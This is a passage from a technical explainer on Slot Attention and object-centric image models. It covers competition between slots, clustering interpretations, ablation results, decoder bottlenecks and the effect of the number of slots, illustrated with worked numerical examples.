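| Mug, red part | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Mug, blue part | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Book, red part | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Book, blue part | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

For the red part of the mug, the two exponentials are e³ ≈ 20.1 and e² ≈ 7.4, so slot 1 gets 20.1 / 27.5 ≈ 0.73 of the patch. Slot 1's four shares add up to 2, and its new first number is

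(0.73 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0 + 0.31 × 0.1) / 2 ≈ 0.69.

Slot 1 moves to about (0.69, 0.31), and slot 2 to its mirror image, (0.31, 0.69). Each slot is now closer to one pair of patches, which makes the next round's shares more unequal. Slot 1 then moves to (0.81, 0.19) and (0.90, 0.10). In the third round, its shares of the mug patches are 0.96 and 0.93, and its shares of the book patches are 0.04 and 0.07. A slight difference between the starting slots has become a nearly complete division into mug and book.

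Now suppose the encoder describes the same patches by colour, with one number for red and one for blue. The red parts of the mug and the book are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), and their blue parts are (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.9). These are the same four vectors as before, attached to different patches, so the arithmetic doesn't change. Slot 1 again moves to (0.69, 0.31), and in the third round it has 0.96 of the mug's red part and 0.93 of the book's. One slot ends up with everything red and the other with everything blue.

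Competition divides the patches in both cases, but the features determine what the groups have in common. Locatello and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, writing that Slot Attention "does not know about objects per-se". It can group patches by object, colour or region of space, and they rely on the whole network's training task to steer it towards objects.

In a real network, the features contain several kinds of information, and the learned matrices can change their relative weight. If four numbers described each patch (mug, book, red and blue), a matrix that set the colour numbers to zero would lead to grouping by object, while one that kept only the colour numbers would lead to grouping by colour. Joy and colleagues suggest that the key and query matrices act as a learned measure of similarity in this way, but they did not test the idea. The matrices can only reweight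 information that the encoder has put into the features.

### Competition for patches and ordinary attention

Ordinary attention, the central operation in Transformer networks, uses the same dot products but normalises them over the patches rather than over the slots. Each slot's shares therefore sum to one regardless of the other slots' shares.

The difference shows when two slots start near the same object. In the mug-and-book example, with patches described by object, suppose the slots start at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), both closer to the mug. With competition, slot 1 takes most of the mug patches because it matches them better. Slot 2 is left mostly with the book and moves to about (0.23, 0.77) after one round. With ordinary attention, slot 1 has no effect on slot 2, which drifts further towards the mug and reaches (0.91, 0.09) after three rounds. Both slots then describe the mug, and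 neither describes the book.

When Locatello and colleagues made this change in the full model, the scores fell considerably, both for finding objects and for predicting their properties. They also had to replace the weighted mean with a weighted sum, because the shares were already normalised over positions. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2022), in *Towards Self-Supervised Learning of Global and Object-Centric Representations*, also found competition important for attention-based object discovery on CLEVR.

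Despite the competition between slots, the trained model typically spreads the plain background of CLEVR6 images evenly over all the slots. In one set of five training runs with eleven slots, only one model put the background in its own slot. How the slots divide the background doesn't affect the published FG-ARI scores.

### Slot Attention as a clustering method

Soft k-means assigns points by distance, not by dot product, but the two are closely related. The squared distance between a slot and a feature vector expands to

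‖s − x‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 s · x.

At a given position, ‖x‖² is the same for every slot, so it cancels in the softmax. If all slots also have the same length, ‖s‖² cancels too, leaving only the dot product. Soft k-means with sharpness β then gives the same shares as the stripped-down rule with sharpness 2β. The starting slots (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have equal lengths, so soft k-means with sharpness 2.5 would reproduce the table above. If the lengths differ, the dot product favors longer slots on patches that point in their direction.

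Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, relate the module to a statistical method for clustering points on a sphere. The method assumes each point came from one of several clusters, each centred on a direction. It alternates between estimating which cluster produced each point and re-estimating the clusters, much as Slot Attention alternates between shares and slots. The statistical method also estimates how large each cluster is. Krimmel and colleagues prove that the weighted mean in step 4 in general loses the equivalent information, which is the fraction of the image a slot has taken, while a weighted sum can preserve it.

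A plain weighted sum causes another problem. In the worked example, it would move slot 1 to (1.38, 0.62) instead of (0.69, 0.31). A slot with many patches grows longer, its dot products grow with it, and it takes more patches in the next round. Joy and colleagues ran such a version on 1,000 random points with ten slots, and only one slot was still active by the twelfth round. Dividing by the total share prevents this. In the full module, which also normalises the slots' numbers in every round, Krimmel and colleagues got good results from a scaled-down weighted sum.

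Locatello and colleagues tested how much the learned parts add to plain clustering. They removed the GRU, the normalisation and the three matrices together, but kept the learned encoder and decoder. On CLEVR6, this version had an FG-ARI of 75.5%, compared with 98.8% for the full model.

A clustering rule with no learned similarity or update therefore achieves much of the full module's score on these pictures, provided that training shapes the features. The module's learned parts account for the remaining 23 points, but the test doesn't show how. They might make objects easier to tell apart, or only make training more stable. In separate tests, the GRU noticeably improved the score, and normalisation also helped. Joy and colleagues suspect that the GRU mainly limits how far a slot moves in one round, acting as a kind of step size, but they haven't tested this.

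### Why any slot can hold any object

Locatello and colleagues prove that the module has two symmetries. Shuffling the feature vectors doesn't change the resulting slots, and shuffling the starting slots only puts the same results in a different order. If π₁ is any reordering of the inputs and π₂ any reordering of the slots,

SlotAttention(π₁ · inputs, π₂ · slots) = π₂ · SlotAttention(inputs, slots).

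The proof is that every learned part treats all positions alike and all slots alike, and the only operations that combine positions or slots are sums, which don't depend on order.

All slots use the same weights and draw their starting values from the same distribution, so no slot can acquire a permanent role, such as always describing the left side of the picture or red things. Which slot ends up with which object depends on the random draw. When Locatello and colleagues gave each slot its own learned starting distribution, the model became slightly better at predicting properties but worse at finding objects without labels.

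The module treats an image as an unordered collection of vectors, so neighbouring pixels have no special relation to each other. Without the position code, two identical red cubes in different places would give almost the same features, and the module would have little to separate them by. Removing the code significantly lowers the score for finding objects. Slots usually cover connected regions because position is one of the features they cluster, not because the module requires regions to be connected.

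### The 2020 results and the Slot MLP control

Locatello and colleagues trained their model on three synthetic datasets and compared its results with published scores for IODINE and with those of Slot MLP, their own control. The table gives FG-ARI as a percentage, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Model | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 99.5 ± 0.2 (four runs) |
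| IODINE | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 76.7 ± 5.6 | 99.2 ± 0.4 |
| Slot MLP | 60.4 ± 6.6 | 60.3 ± 1.8 | 25.1 ± 34.3 |

Slot MLP replaces the grouping module with a plain network but keeps the same encoder, decoder, loss, images and number of slots. The large gap shows that several slots and a decoder that blends them are not enough to group these images well. On Tetrominoes, Slot MLP's standard deviation is larger than its average score, so its results must have varied widely between runs.

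The control can't show that competition causes the difference, because replacing the module removes several properties together:

- The slots no longer compete for features.
- The slots are no longer interchangeable. Each has its own set of output weights, so the network has to learn separately, for each slot, how to fill it with a given object.
- There are no random starting values and no repeated rounds.
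- A slot is no longer an average of features from particular positions, and nothing ties it to a region of the image.
- The network sees less detail, because Locatello and colleagues shrink the features to a 16 by 16 grid to keep its size manageable.

Locatello and colleagues blame the fixed order of the slots, which is a different property from competition. The test that changes only the direction of the softmax comes closer to isolating competition, since it keeps the rounds, the random start and the shared weights. The version without learned matrices scored 15 points higher than Slot MLP on CLEVR6, although Slot MLP has millions of learned weights in place of the module.

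Slot MLP also keeps the competition between masks in the decoder, which may explain why it scores well above chance on two of the datasets. Slot Attention differs from MONet, whose masks stopped matching the objects when Komatsu and colleagues measured its reconstruction error on the blended picture. Slot Attention trains on that kind of error and still separates objects, perhaps because its grouping module encourages the separation that MONet's loss encourages.

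As with IODINE, labels influenced the published results. Locatello and colleagues used the ARI score on 320 CLEVR training images to choose the learning rate and other settings, then used almost the same settings for all three datasets.

### The run that cut the image into stripes

One of the five Tetrominoes runs divided the images into stripes instead of pieces. Locatello and colleagues excluded it, so the score of 99.5 is an average over four runs. If the excluded run had scored zero, the average over all five would have been about 80.

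They justify the exclusion by noting that the striped model reconstructed its training images much less accurately, so a user could have spotted the failure without labels. That is a fair defence of the method's practical value. But this run had the same architecture, data and settings as the other four and differed only in its random numbers. The stripes satisfied the competition rule just as well as the pieces, since the shares at every position still summed to one. The two outcomes differed in reconstruction error, which was lower when the slots followed the pieces.

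The stripes are also consistent with viewing the module as a clustering method. Every feature vector includes a position code, and if position dominates the similarity scores early in training, nearby pixels will be grouped together regardless of what they show. The decoder can then learn to draw stripes, and training may get stuck there. Gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training helps avoid this.

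Krimmel and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on CLEVR6. All five of their runs with the standard weighted mean found objects, but two out of five runs divided the image by location with each of two alternatives based on a weighted sum. In a later experiment with more slots, one run out of three produced vertical stripes. Like Locatello and colleagues, they left the failed runs out of their averages. With so few runs, the difference between versions could be chance, but the failures show that stripes can also appear on datasets other than Tetrominoes.

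### Images without colour, and scenes with more objects

The worked example raises the possibility that Slot Attention groups only by colour. Locatello and colleagues tested this by retraining the model on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, where it scored 98.5, almost the same as with colour. As with IODINE on grey CLEVR, this rules out only a dependence on hue.

A version of Multi-dSprites with white shapes on a black background is a harder test, because every object pixel has the same value. Where two shapes overlap, no visible edge separates them, so a model can divide the combined outline correctly only if it has learned what single shapes look like. Slot Attention scored 69.4 on these images, against 91.3 on the coloured version, though the white images are a separate dataset and the model had four slots instead of six. IODINE averaged 64.8 on the white images and varied much more between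 runs. Since colour could not distinguish the shapes, Slot Attention's features must have carried useful information about outline and position.

The shared starting distribution also makes it possible to add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, using seven slots, then tested on scenes with up to ten objects, using eleven slots. The groupings remained good, and running more than three rounds at test time improved them, especially in crowded scenes. Krimmel and colleagues used pretrained features and single frames from the more realistic MOVi videos. In their tests, standard Slot Attention, trained on frames from scenes with at most six objects, reached an FG-ARI of 0.74 on scenes with up to 23 objects.

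A model that had memorised whole arrangements couldn't do this, so the trained network must apply a grouping rule that works for any number of objects. But the new CLEVR scenes contain more of the same kinds of solids, in the same kind of setting as the training scenes, so success there doesn't show that the rule extends to objects that look different.

### Training on object properties

The grouping module doesn't need a decoder. In a second experiment, Locatello and colleagues trained it to list the shape, colour, size, material and position of each object in CLEVR scenes with up to ten objects. They provided labels for these properties but no object outlines. During training, an algorithm paired each slot's answer with the object it fitted best, and the network learned to reduce the remaining errors.

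The shares from step 3 still came to follow the objects, with an ARI of 78.0 against the annotated outlines. The model also predicted properties far better than the Slot MLP control. When position didn't count, its average precision, which rewards correct predictions and penalises false ones, was 94.3, against 19.8 for the control.

The training targets in this experiment specify that each slot should represent one object, because the labels have one entry per object and each slot has to produce one entry. A slot that covered half of each of two cubes would produce a wrong answer. The labels therefore make some groupings more useful than others, as reconstruction does in the other experiments. These results don't show that the module finds objects whatever task it is trained on.

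### Which parts of the module matter

Later researchers removed or replaced more of the module. In *Inverted-Attention Transformers Can Learn Object Representations*, Wu, Greff and colleagues (2023) instead started with a standard Transformer and looked for the smallest set of changes that would make it perform as well as specialised Slot Attention models. They tested several intermediate architectures on seven image and video datasets. Simply inverting the attention, so that it normalises over the slots instead of the inputs, gave results competitive with the best Slot Attention models "in several domains".

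This is stronger evidence for competition than the Slot MLP control, because Wu and colleagues began with a general-purpose architecture and added one property. It also suggests that combining a GRU with repeated rounds isn't essential. But the claim covers only several domains, and a standard Transformer already includes dot-product attention and a stack of layers that update the vectors repeatedly.

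In *Simplified priors for Object-Centric Learning*, Patil, Radler and colleagues (2024) removed the repetition. Their model, SAMP, has no GRU and groups the features in a single round. It computes its starting slots from the image instead of drawing them at random, using alternating layers of filters and max-pooling, which passes on only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. A softmax over the slots then divides the features as in step 3. Patil and colleagues report that SAMP matches or beats earlier methods on standard benchmarks, including CLEVR6, Multi-dSprites and Tetrominoes.

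SAMP seems to conflict with the original ablations, in which Slot Attention clearly benefited from more than one round. The different starting points probably explain this. A random slot contains no information about the image, so the first round mostly gives it some, and only later rounds can refine the grouping. A slot computed from the image has that information from the start. Repetition can also hinder training. Locatello and colleagues found that training with more than three rounds slowed learning, and the survey *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) reports the criticism that updating slots in sequence makes training gradients unstable.

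Ablations in *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* (2025) also suggest that the starting slots matter. On COCO photographs, the sum of ARI and FG-ARI rose from 56.9 to 68.3 when an extra layer gave the starting slots information about the image before grouping began. The layer helped only if the slots received information from the image before they exchanged information with one another. With the order reversed, the sum was 49.6, lower than without the layer.

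In these experiments, the GRU, the repeated rounds and the random start could all be replaced. Joy and colleagues' version, which has no learned parts, comes close to full Slot Attention on photographs when a pretrained network supplies the features. The softmax over slots remains in every successful version, and Patil and colleagues got better results with it than without it. They also list two other sources of competition in their model, SAMP: the max-pooling layers and the decoder, whose masks have to share every pixel. Neither SAMP nor the 2020 ablations of object discovery removed competition in the decoder, so the effect of the grouping module has always been measured with that competition present.

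## How the decoder and the size of the code affect the grouping

Reconstruction favours dividing an image only if a single slot can't rebuild the whole image. If a decoder could draw any picture from one vector, one slot could take every pixel and the others could stay empty. The masks would still sum to one, and the reconstruction error could still be zero. A slot model that learns by reconstruction therefore needs a limit on what one slot can draw, and the kind of limit affects where the borders between slots fall.

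Suppose a four-pixel image shows two objects of two pixels each. In the plain version, one object is black (0) and the other is white (1). In the striped version, each object has one black and one white pixel. The table gives the lowest average squared error possible for each division.

| Image and decoder | Everything in one slot | One slot per object | One slot per colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain objects, decoder paints one shade per slot | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
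| Striped objects, decoder paints one shade per slot | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Either image, decoder can draw anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder that paints one shade per slot separates the plain objects, but only because each has its own colour. On the striped image, it favours cutting both objects in half. A decoder that could draw one striped object but not two would have zero error with either two-slot division of the striped image. The choice between them would then depend on something else, such as how hard the outlines are to describe.

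### The spatial broadcast decoder

MONet, IODINE and the original Slot Attention all use a spatial broadcast decoder. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) developed it for autoencoders with a single code. The filters of a conventional image decoder have no direct information about where they are in the picture, so the decoder has to learn a complicated function to put an object in the right place. The broadcast decoder avoids this by supplying the coordinates directly.

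Since every position receives the same code z, the colour of a pixel depends only on z and the pixel's coordinates, apart from possible effects at the edges of the picture:

colour(x, y) = f(z, x, y)

One function f draws the whole picture. To draw a red square, f only has to check whether x and y lie between limits that the code specifies. Watters and colleagues describe this as little more than a thresholding operation. Two squares need two sets of limits, and a surface covered in brushstrokes needs a function that changes many times over a short distance. A small network approximates such functions poorly, so a slot best reconstructs a region that has a simple outline and an even surface.

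This preference doesn't limit a slot to one object. Watters and colleagues got good reconstructions of entire simple rooms with an object inside, using a single code and no slots. They warn that the decoder may do worse on images that require it to position patterns relative to one another or to relate distant parts. How much one slot can hold therefore depends on the scene as well as the decoder.

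### Reconstruction bottlenecks in GENESIS

IODINE separated objects much less well when Greff and colleagues gave it a conventional decoder. *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*, a later paper by Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020), helps to explain why the decoder matters. They use the term "reconstruction bottleneck" for a limit that prevents a model from rebuilding an image as a single component. They studied GENESIS, a slot model that, like MONet, has one network for masks and another for appearance. Unlike MONet, GENESIS also compresses each mask into a short code.

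Engelcke and colleagues varied how many numbers each slot's appearance code contains in two versions of the appearance network. The original has a broadcast decoder, and the modified version has a more powerful encoder and decoder, like those in the mask network. For a code of 16 numbers, the broadcast decoder has about 33,000 weights and the stronger decoder about 985,000, calculated from the listed layer sizes. The researchers trained both versions with five code sizes on Multi-dSprites, Objects Room and ShapeStacks, a set of simulated towers of blocks. They did three runs per condition, for a total of 90 models.

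With the broadcast decoder, GENESIS divided the images at every code size from 1 to 256 numbers, and the scores dropped only when the code was very small. Engelcke and colleagues tested the stronger decoder with codes of 1 to 16 numbers, and it produced good divisions only within a narrow range of small sizes. With larger codes, the model consistently put the whole image into one slot, though it could still reconstruct the image well.

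To find out why, they trained each appearance network alone, with one code for the whole image. GENESIS trains towards a preset reconstruction error, here 0.5655, so they recorded whether a single code could reach it within 500,000 training steps. The results for Multi-dSprites were as follows.

| Numbers in the code | Broadcast decoder | Stronger decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | final error 0.5885 | final error 0.6008 |
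| 8 | final error 0.5730 | final error 0.5697 |
| 16 | final error 0.5697 | final error 0.5660 |
| 32 | final error 0.5676 | target reached after 79,000 steps |
| 256 | final error 0.5674 | target reached after 8,000 steps |

The broadcast decoder never reaches the target, and enlarging the code beyond 32 numbers hardly helps, so the limit must come from the decoder's structure. The stronger decoder has no such limit, so the size of the code determines how much of an image a slot can reconstruct. With the stronger decoder, GENESIS tended to divide images at the code sizes where a single code fell well short of the target, although Engelcke and colleagues say only that the two ranges of code sizes "somewhat" correlate.

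The collapse into one slot happened with the same images, number of slots and competition between masks as the successful divisions, so these three conditions together are not enough to make a model use several slots. The comparison between the two decoders does not isolate the decoder's effect, because the version with the stronger decoder also had a stronger encoder. Within that version, however, only the code size changed.

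A bottleneck explains why the model divides a scene at all, but where the borders fall depends on which pieces the limited decoder can draw. Engelcke and colleagues think bottlenecks are sufficient to separate the parts of a scene when those parts are about equally complex, but they question whether this would hold for a real room with plain walls and patterned furniture. A limit loose enough for one slot to hold a patterned sofa might also let one slot hold both a wall and a plain door. A limit tight enough to separate the door from the wall might cut the sofa into pieces.

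### Textured objects in MONet and Slot Attention

In *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022) made the objects' surfaces more complex but kept their shapes. They used neural style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another, to give the objects in Multi-dSprites and CLEVR the brushwork of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They left the backgrounds unchanged.

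With its usual settings, MONet grouped the pixels mainly by colour. A slot often held same-coloured fragments of several objects that were far apart. Papa and colleagues call this hyper-segmentation. Unlike over-segmentation, it mixes pieces of different objects in one slot. Slot Attention blurred the brushwork but kept objects together better. It still split some of them, but it didn't combine fragments of distant objects.

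MONet had a lower reconstruction error than Slot Attention, despite its much worse ARI. Its slots produced almost plain colours, and its masks supplied the pattern, as in the second row of the four-pixel example. Poor reconstruction had revealed the failure in the striped Tetrominoes run, but on these textured images, choosing the model with the lower reconstruction error would have meant choosing the one with the worse grouping. Papa and colleagues also trained a simple network to predict object properties from the slots. The network's success correlated strongly with ARI and much more weakly with reconstruction error.

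They attribute the difference to how the models produce shape and appearance. In Slot Attention, one decoder produces a slot's shape and appearance from the same vector, so a slot that covered scattered red specks would have to encode the position of every speck. MONet's masks come from its attention network, so MONet can pick out red specks all over the image without fitting their positions into a slot's code.

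MONet's loss includes a penalty for masks that the slot's code can't reproduce. Papa and colleagues trained 36 models, varying the weight of this penalty from 0.05 to 5 along with two other settings. Even the best model still grouped by colour, although its reconstructions were now blurred. When they gave Slot Attention a much deeper encoder and decoder and a code of 512 numbers, its reconstructions became sharper and a single slot held a whole object more often.

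The explanation fits both models, but they also differ in their grouping steps and losses, and Papa and colleagues didn't build a version of either that changed only the number of modules. Having one module may make scattered groups harder to represent, but earlier results suggest that it doesn't always prevent them. IODINE draws outline and surface with one decoder, yet it still divided photographs mainly by colour.

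### Whether the two studies conflict

Papa and colleagues also varied the code size by itself, from 8 to 128 numbers in MONet and from 32 to 512 in Slot Attention. Larger codes didn't repair the separation. In one version of the paper, they reported that MONet's separation got worse with larger codes, but in another they reported no significant change in ARI for either model. They trained only two models per size, too few to settle a difference that small. Slot Attention's training also became unstable with large codes.

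Engelcke and colleagues, by contrast, found that the code size could determine whether the division was good or collapsed completely, but only with the stronger decoder. With the broadcast decoder, the kind used in MONet and Slot Attention, they too found that code size made little difference over a wide range. Papa and colleagues distinguish the size of the code, which they call the representation bottleneck, from the reconstruction bottleneck, which is how easily the model can reconstruct the data. A small code is only one way to create a reconstruction bottleneck.

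The results for stronger decoders are harder to reconcile, since a stronger decoder made GENESIS collapse but helped Slot Attention, most likely because the images differed. A decoder that can draw one painted cube may still be unable to draw six painted solids from a single vector, in which case the bottleneck remains. The deeper version of Slot Attention also kept the broadcast step. Papa and colleagues could have checked whether the bottleneck remained by training their deeper network with a single slot, as Engelcke and colleagues did with theirs, but they don't report doing so.

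If this explanation is right, a decoder has to be strong enough to draw one object with its surface but too weak to draw the whole scene. That range depends on the training images, so a designer can't choose a suitable decoder from the architecture alone.

### Adding a preference for compact regions

A designer can also discourage scattered groups directly. Chakravarthy, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Spotlight Attention*, add a spatial-locality prior to Slot Attention's grouping module. Before the softmax divides patch i among the slots, they add a term αᵢₖ to each slot's score:

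aᵢₖ = exp(Mᵢₖ + αᵢₖ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ + αᵢₗ)

In each round, the module adjusts α in a few small steps. It calculates the centre cₖ of each slot's patches and their spread vₖ, the average squared distance from the centre. It then changes α to reduce the penalty

Σₖ<ₗ exp(−‖cₖ − cₗ‖² / (vₖ + vₗ)) + λ Σ αᵢₖ².

If two slots have centres four patches apart and both spreads are 8, the first term is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. If both spreads shrink to 2, it falls to e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.02. The penalty therefore favours compact slots that are far apart. The second term keeps α small, which prevents a slot's attention from collapsing to a point.

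On ClevrTex, the prior raised Slot Attention's FG-ARI from 0.62 to 0.71 with eleven slots and from 0.45 to 0.65 with seven. The gains on Multi-dSprites, Objects Room and ShapeStacks were 0.03 or less, but Slot Attention already scored at least 0.80 on each. Chakravarthy and colleagues report that the seven-slot gain is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because they ran each version only three times and the seven-slot baseline had a standard error of 0.23.

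Slot Attention's features already include a position code, so the model had the information it needed to form compact groups. The gain on ClevrTex suggests that training on reconstruction alone didn't lead the model to use that information well. The prior builds in part of the correct grouping, because the solids in ClevrTex are mostly compact. It would be less suitable for a bicycle or a fence, and it favors a compact patch of floor as much as a cube. The prior also gives each slot a preferred starting area, learned from the training images, so the slots are no longer fully interchangeable.

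### Decoders that can draw fine detail

A weak decoder helps to separate objects, but it blurs their details. A more expressive one draws the details but tends to let a slot capture the whole image. Singh, Deng and Ahn (2021), in *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose*, call this the slot-decoding dilemma. Their model, SLATE, keeps Slot Attention's grouping module but uses a Transformer as the decoder:

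1. A small autoencoder converts each image patch into a token, which is one entry from a fixed list of patch types.
2. Slot Attention groups the tokens, each combined with a code for its position.
3. The Transformer predicts the image's tokens one at a time, row by row, from all the slots and the tokens that come before.

SLATE's Transformer decoder doesn't produce a mask for each slot, so the only masks come from the grouping module, and the slots no longer compete for pixels in the decoder. SLATE therefore provides a test of competition in the grouping module without competition in the decoder, which the ablations of Slot Attention's object discovery lacked.

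The slots still tend to follow objects. Singh and colleagues compared the masks by eye and found SLATE's clearly better on textured images. On textured digits, SLATE separated the digit from its background, while Slot Attention with the usual decoder failed to. The FG-ARI scores that Chakravarthy and colleagues list are more mixed. SLATE scores higher than Slot Attention on ClevrTex (0.73 against 0.62) but lower on ShapeStacks (0.65 against 0.80) and Objects Room (0.57 against 0.86). SLATE's masks are coarser because it works patch by patch, which may partly explain the lower scores.

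It isn't obvious why SLATE uses several slots instead of putting everything into one. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Transformer learns to fill in details such as shadows and occlusions, and needs the slots only to specify which objects are present and where. This explains what information the slots should carry, but not why they divide it by object.

The encoder may be the reason. Each token describes a single patch, and a slot averages over the patches it covers. In the earlier mug-and-book example, a slot that covered all four patches equally would average to (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't show what each patch contained. Several slots covering different regions would lose less information. If so, SLATE still has a bottleneck, but it is in the grouping module instead of the decoder. Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

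A Transformer decoder may also change what a slot needs to include. The usual decoder computes each slot's colours without information about the other slots. When Singh and colleagues combined slots from different images with this decoder, the floor's slot still produced the shadow of an object that was no longer there. SLATE adjusted the shadow to the new object. Its Transformer decoder can compute a shadow from several slots together, so no single slot has to store it.

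Diffusion decoders change the incentive in a similar way. They learn to restore an image from a noisy copy and are also given the slots. The slots add little when the noise is light, because the copy still shows most of the scene, but the decoder depends on them for the layout when the noise is heavy. Because a diffusion decoder can draw fine texture, the pressure to use several slots must come mainly from elsewhere, perhaps from the size of the slots or the averaging in the grouping module.

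Some later models combine an expressive decoder with a target other than pixels. DINOSAUR, for example, uses a Transformer similar to SLATE's to rebuild pretrained features. When Chakravarthy and colleagues added their locality prior to it, its FG-ARI on the MOVi-C videos rose from 68.9 to 72.8. Even with an expressive decoder and pretrained features, the model evidently still benefited from a preference that the designers had to add.

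### What the recovery proof assumes about the decoder

The proof by Brady and colleagues that slots can recover objects relies on assumptions about the scenes and requires a compositional decoder, in which each pixel depends on at most one slot. To measure how far a decoder departs from this requirement, they take every pair of slots, multiply the strengths of the two slots' effects on each pixel, and add up the products over all pairs and pixels. The total is zero only if at most one slot affects each pixel. They trained 180 small networks on artificial data that met their assumptions. Networks that reconstructed the data well and had a low total recovered the true slots, while those with a high total did worse. No existing slot model minimised this total directly, so any model that comes close must do so through other parts of its design. If the scenes don't meet the proof's assumptions,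 a network can satisfy every requirement on the model and still not be guaranteed to have slots that match the objects.

*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, object representations also work for new combinations of familiar objects. The proof again relies on assumptions about the decoder's structure, and it also requires the encoder and decoder to remain consistent with each other. The original recovery proof doesn't cover SLATE, because its Transformer lets every slot affect every patch. Yet in CLEVR scenes with an added mirror, where one pixel can depend on two objects, SLATE drew clearer reflections than Slot Attention with the usual decoder.

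## How the number of slots affects what counts as one object

The decoder limits how much of a scene one slot can hold, and the number of slots limits how many pieces the scene can be divided into. In most slot models, designers set that number in advance instead of having the model learn it, and they usually know how many objects to expect. Locatello and colleagues used seven slots for CLEVR6, whose images contain at most six solids. They used six for Multi-dSprites, which has at most five shapes, and four for Tetrominoes, which shows three pieces. Each choice leaves one slot for the background. *Action-Slot* (2026), which applies slots to recognising activities, describes the maximum number of objects in an image as the usual choice.

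A model trained this way receives no object outlines, but it does receive information about how many objects its images contain, which someone had to look up. For a synthetic dataset, that number is a setting in the rendering program. Photographs have no such setting, and the number of objects in them varies much more.

### One scene at three levels of detail

Suppose an image shows a person holding a cup on a table, in front of a plain wall. A model with two slots might put the person and the cup in one slot, and the table and the wall in the other. With four slots, the person, cup, table and wall could each have their own. With eight, the person's head, torso and arm, the cup's bowl and handle, the table's top and legs, and the wall could each have a separate slot.

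The table gives the FG-ARI of these groupings, leaving out the wall, for three annotators who outlined the scene at different levels of detail.

| Model | Annotator outlined groups (person with cup, table) | Annotator outlined objects (person, cup, table) | Annotator outlined parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two slots | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Four slots | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Eight slots | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

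The eight-slot masks score 0.40 or 1.00 depending on who drew the outlines they are scored against. Over-segmentation and under-segmentation are therefore errors only relative to a chosen level of detail, and that choice depends on the task, as with the stack of chairs.

The number of slots influences whether a model groups things together or splits them into parts. If there are fewer slots than things, at least one slot has to hold more than one thing, and the model tends to combine whatever is easiest to describe together. Extra slots encourage splitting, because two vectors can describe a head and a torso more accurately than one vector can describe both. Slot Attention's loss has no penalty for using another slot, so training favours a split if it reduces the error even slightly.

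The tidy divisions in the example are an assumption, and eight slots could instead divide the person by the colours of their clothes. *HSA* (Madan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained five existing slot models on COCO photographs with two, six and eleven slots, chosen to match the average number of regions, categories and individual objects in an image. With two slots, the ARI against a division into foreground and background was only 16 to 30, where 100 is perfect. Two is the right number of slots for that division, but the models mostly found a different one. On Pascal VOC, whose photographs contain fewer and more prominent objects, the best of the five reached 58.5.

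HSA uses the same three slot counts but also learns from human-drawn outlines on 10% of the training images, and it scored 69 on the COCO division. This advantage is unsurprising because the outlines show the model the same levels of detail that the test uses. Madan and colleagues argue that appearance alone can't supply these levels because categories are human constructs.

### Too many and too few slots in training

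A low ARI doesn't show whether a model split objects or merged them. Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, therefore divided it into two scores. Let p be the number of pixel pairs that the model groups together, t the number that the annotation groups together, and a the number that both do. E is the value of a expected by chance, which is p × t divided by the number of all pairs. Then

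Adjusted Rand Precision (ARP) = (a − E) / (p − E)

Adjusted Rand Recall (ARR) = (a − E) / (t − E)

Precision falls when a slot mixes several objects, and recall falls when an object is spread over several slots. In the cup example, the 16 foreground patches form 120 pairs. The two-slot model groups 60 of these pairs, including all 44 that the annotation of whole objects groups. E is 22, so precision is 22/38 ≈ 0.58 and recall is 1. The eight-slot model has a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.25. The ARI is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

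Zimmermann and colleagues tested Slot Attention on CLEVR scenes with up to ten objects, for which eleven slots are enough. They tried 225 combinations of training and test slot counts, with three training runs for each. When they trained with far too many slots, precision stayed high but recall dropped, so the model was splitting objects. With far too few, both scores dropped, so it was merging some objects and splitting others. A shortage of slots evidently doesn't produce a coarser but otherwise sensible division.

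Correcting the number of slots at test time didn't fix a model trained with the wrong number. The number of slots therefore affects what the network learns to treat as a unit, as well as how many units it can return. Models trained with about eleven slots were much less sensitive to changes at test time. Adding slots had little effect, although removing them lowered precision.

The same pattern appeared when Zimmermann and colleagues used equal numbers of slots in training and testing and tried other models and datasets, including the MOVi videos. Surplus slots often split objects into recognisable parts, such as the sides of a cube, rather than at random. But the sides of a plain cube also differ in brightness, so these splits could reflect either parts or shades. The study leaves open how closely they match human ideas of a part.

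Users can't determine the right number of slots from reconstruction quality, because splitting an object into accurately reconstructed pieces doesn't make the image worse. Across the CLEVR models, reconstruction quality correlated strongly with precision (0.88) but much less with ARI (0.45).

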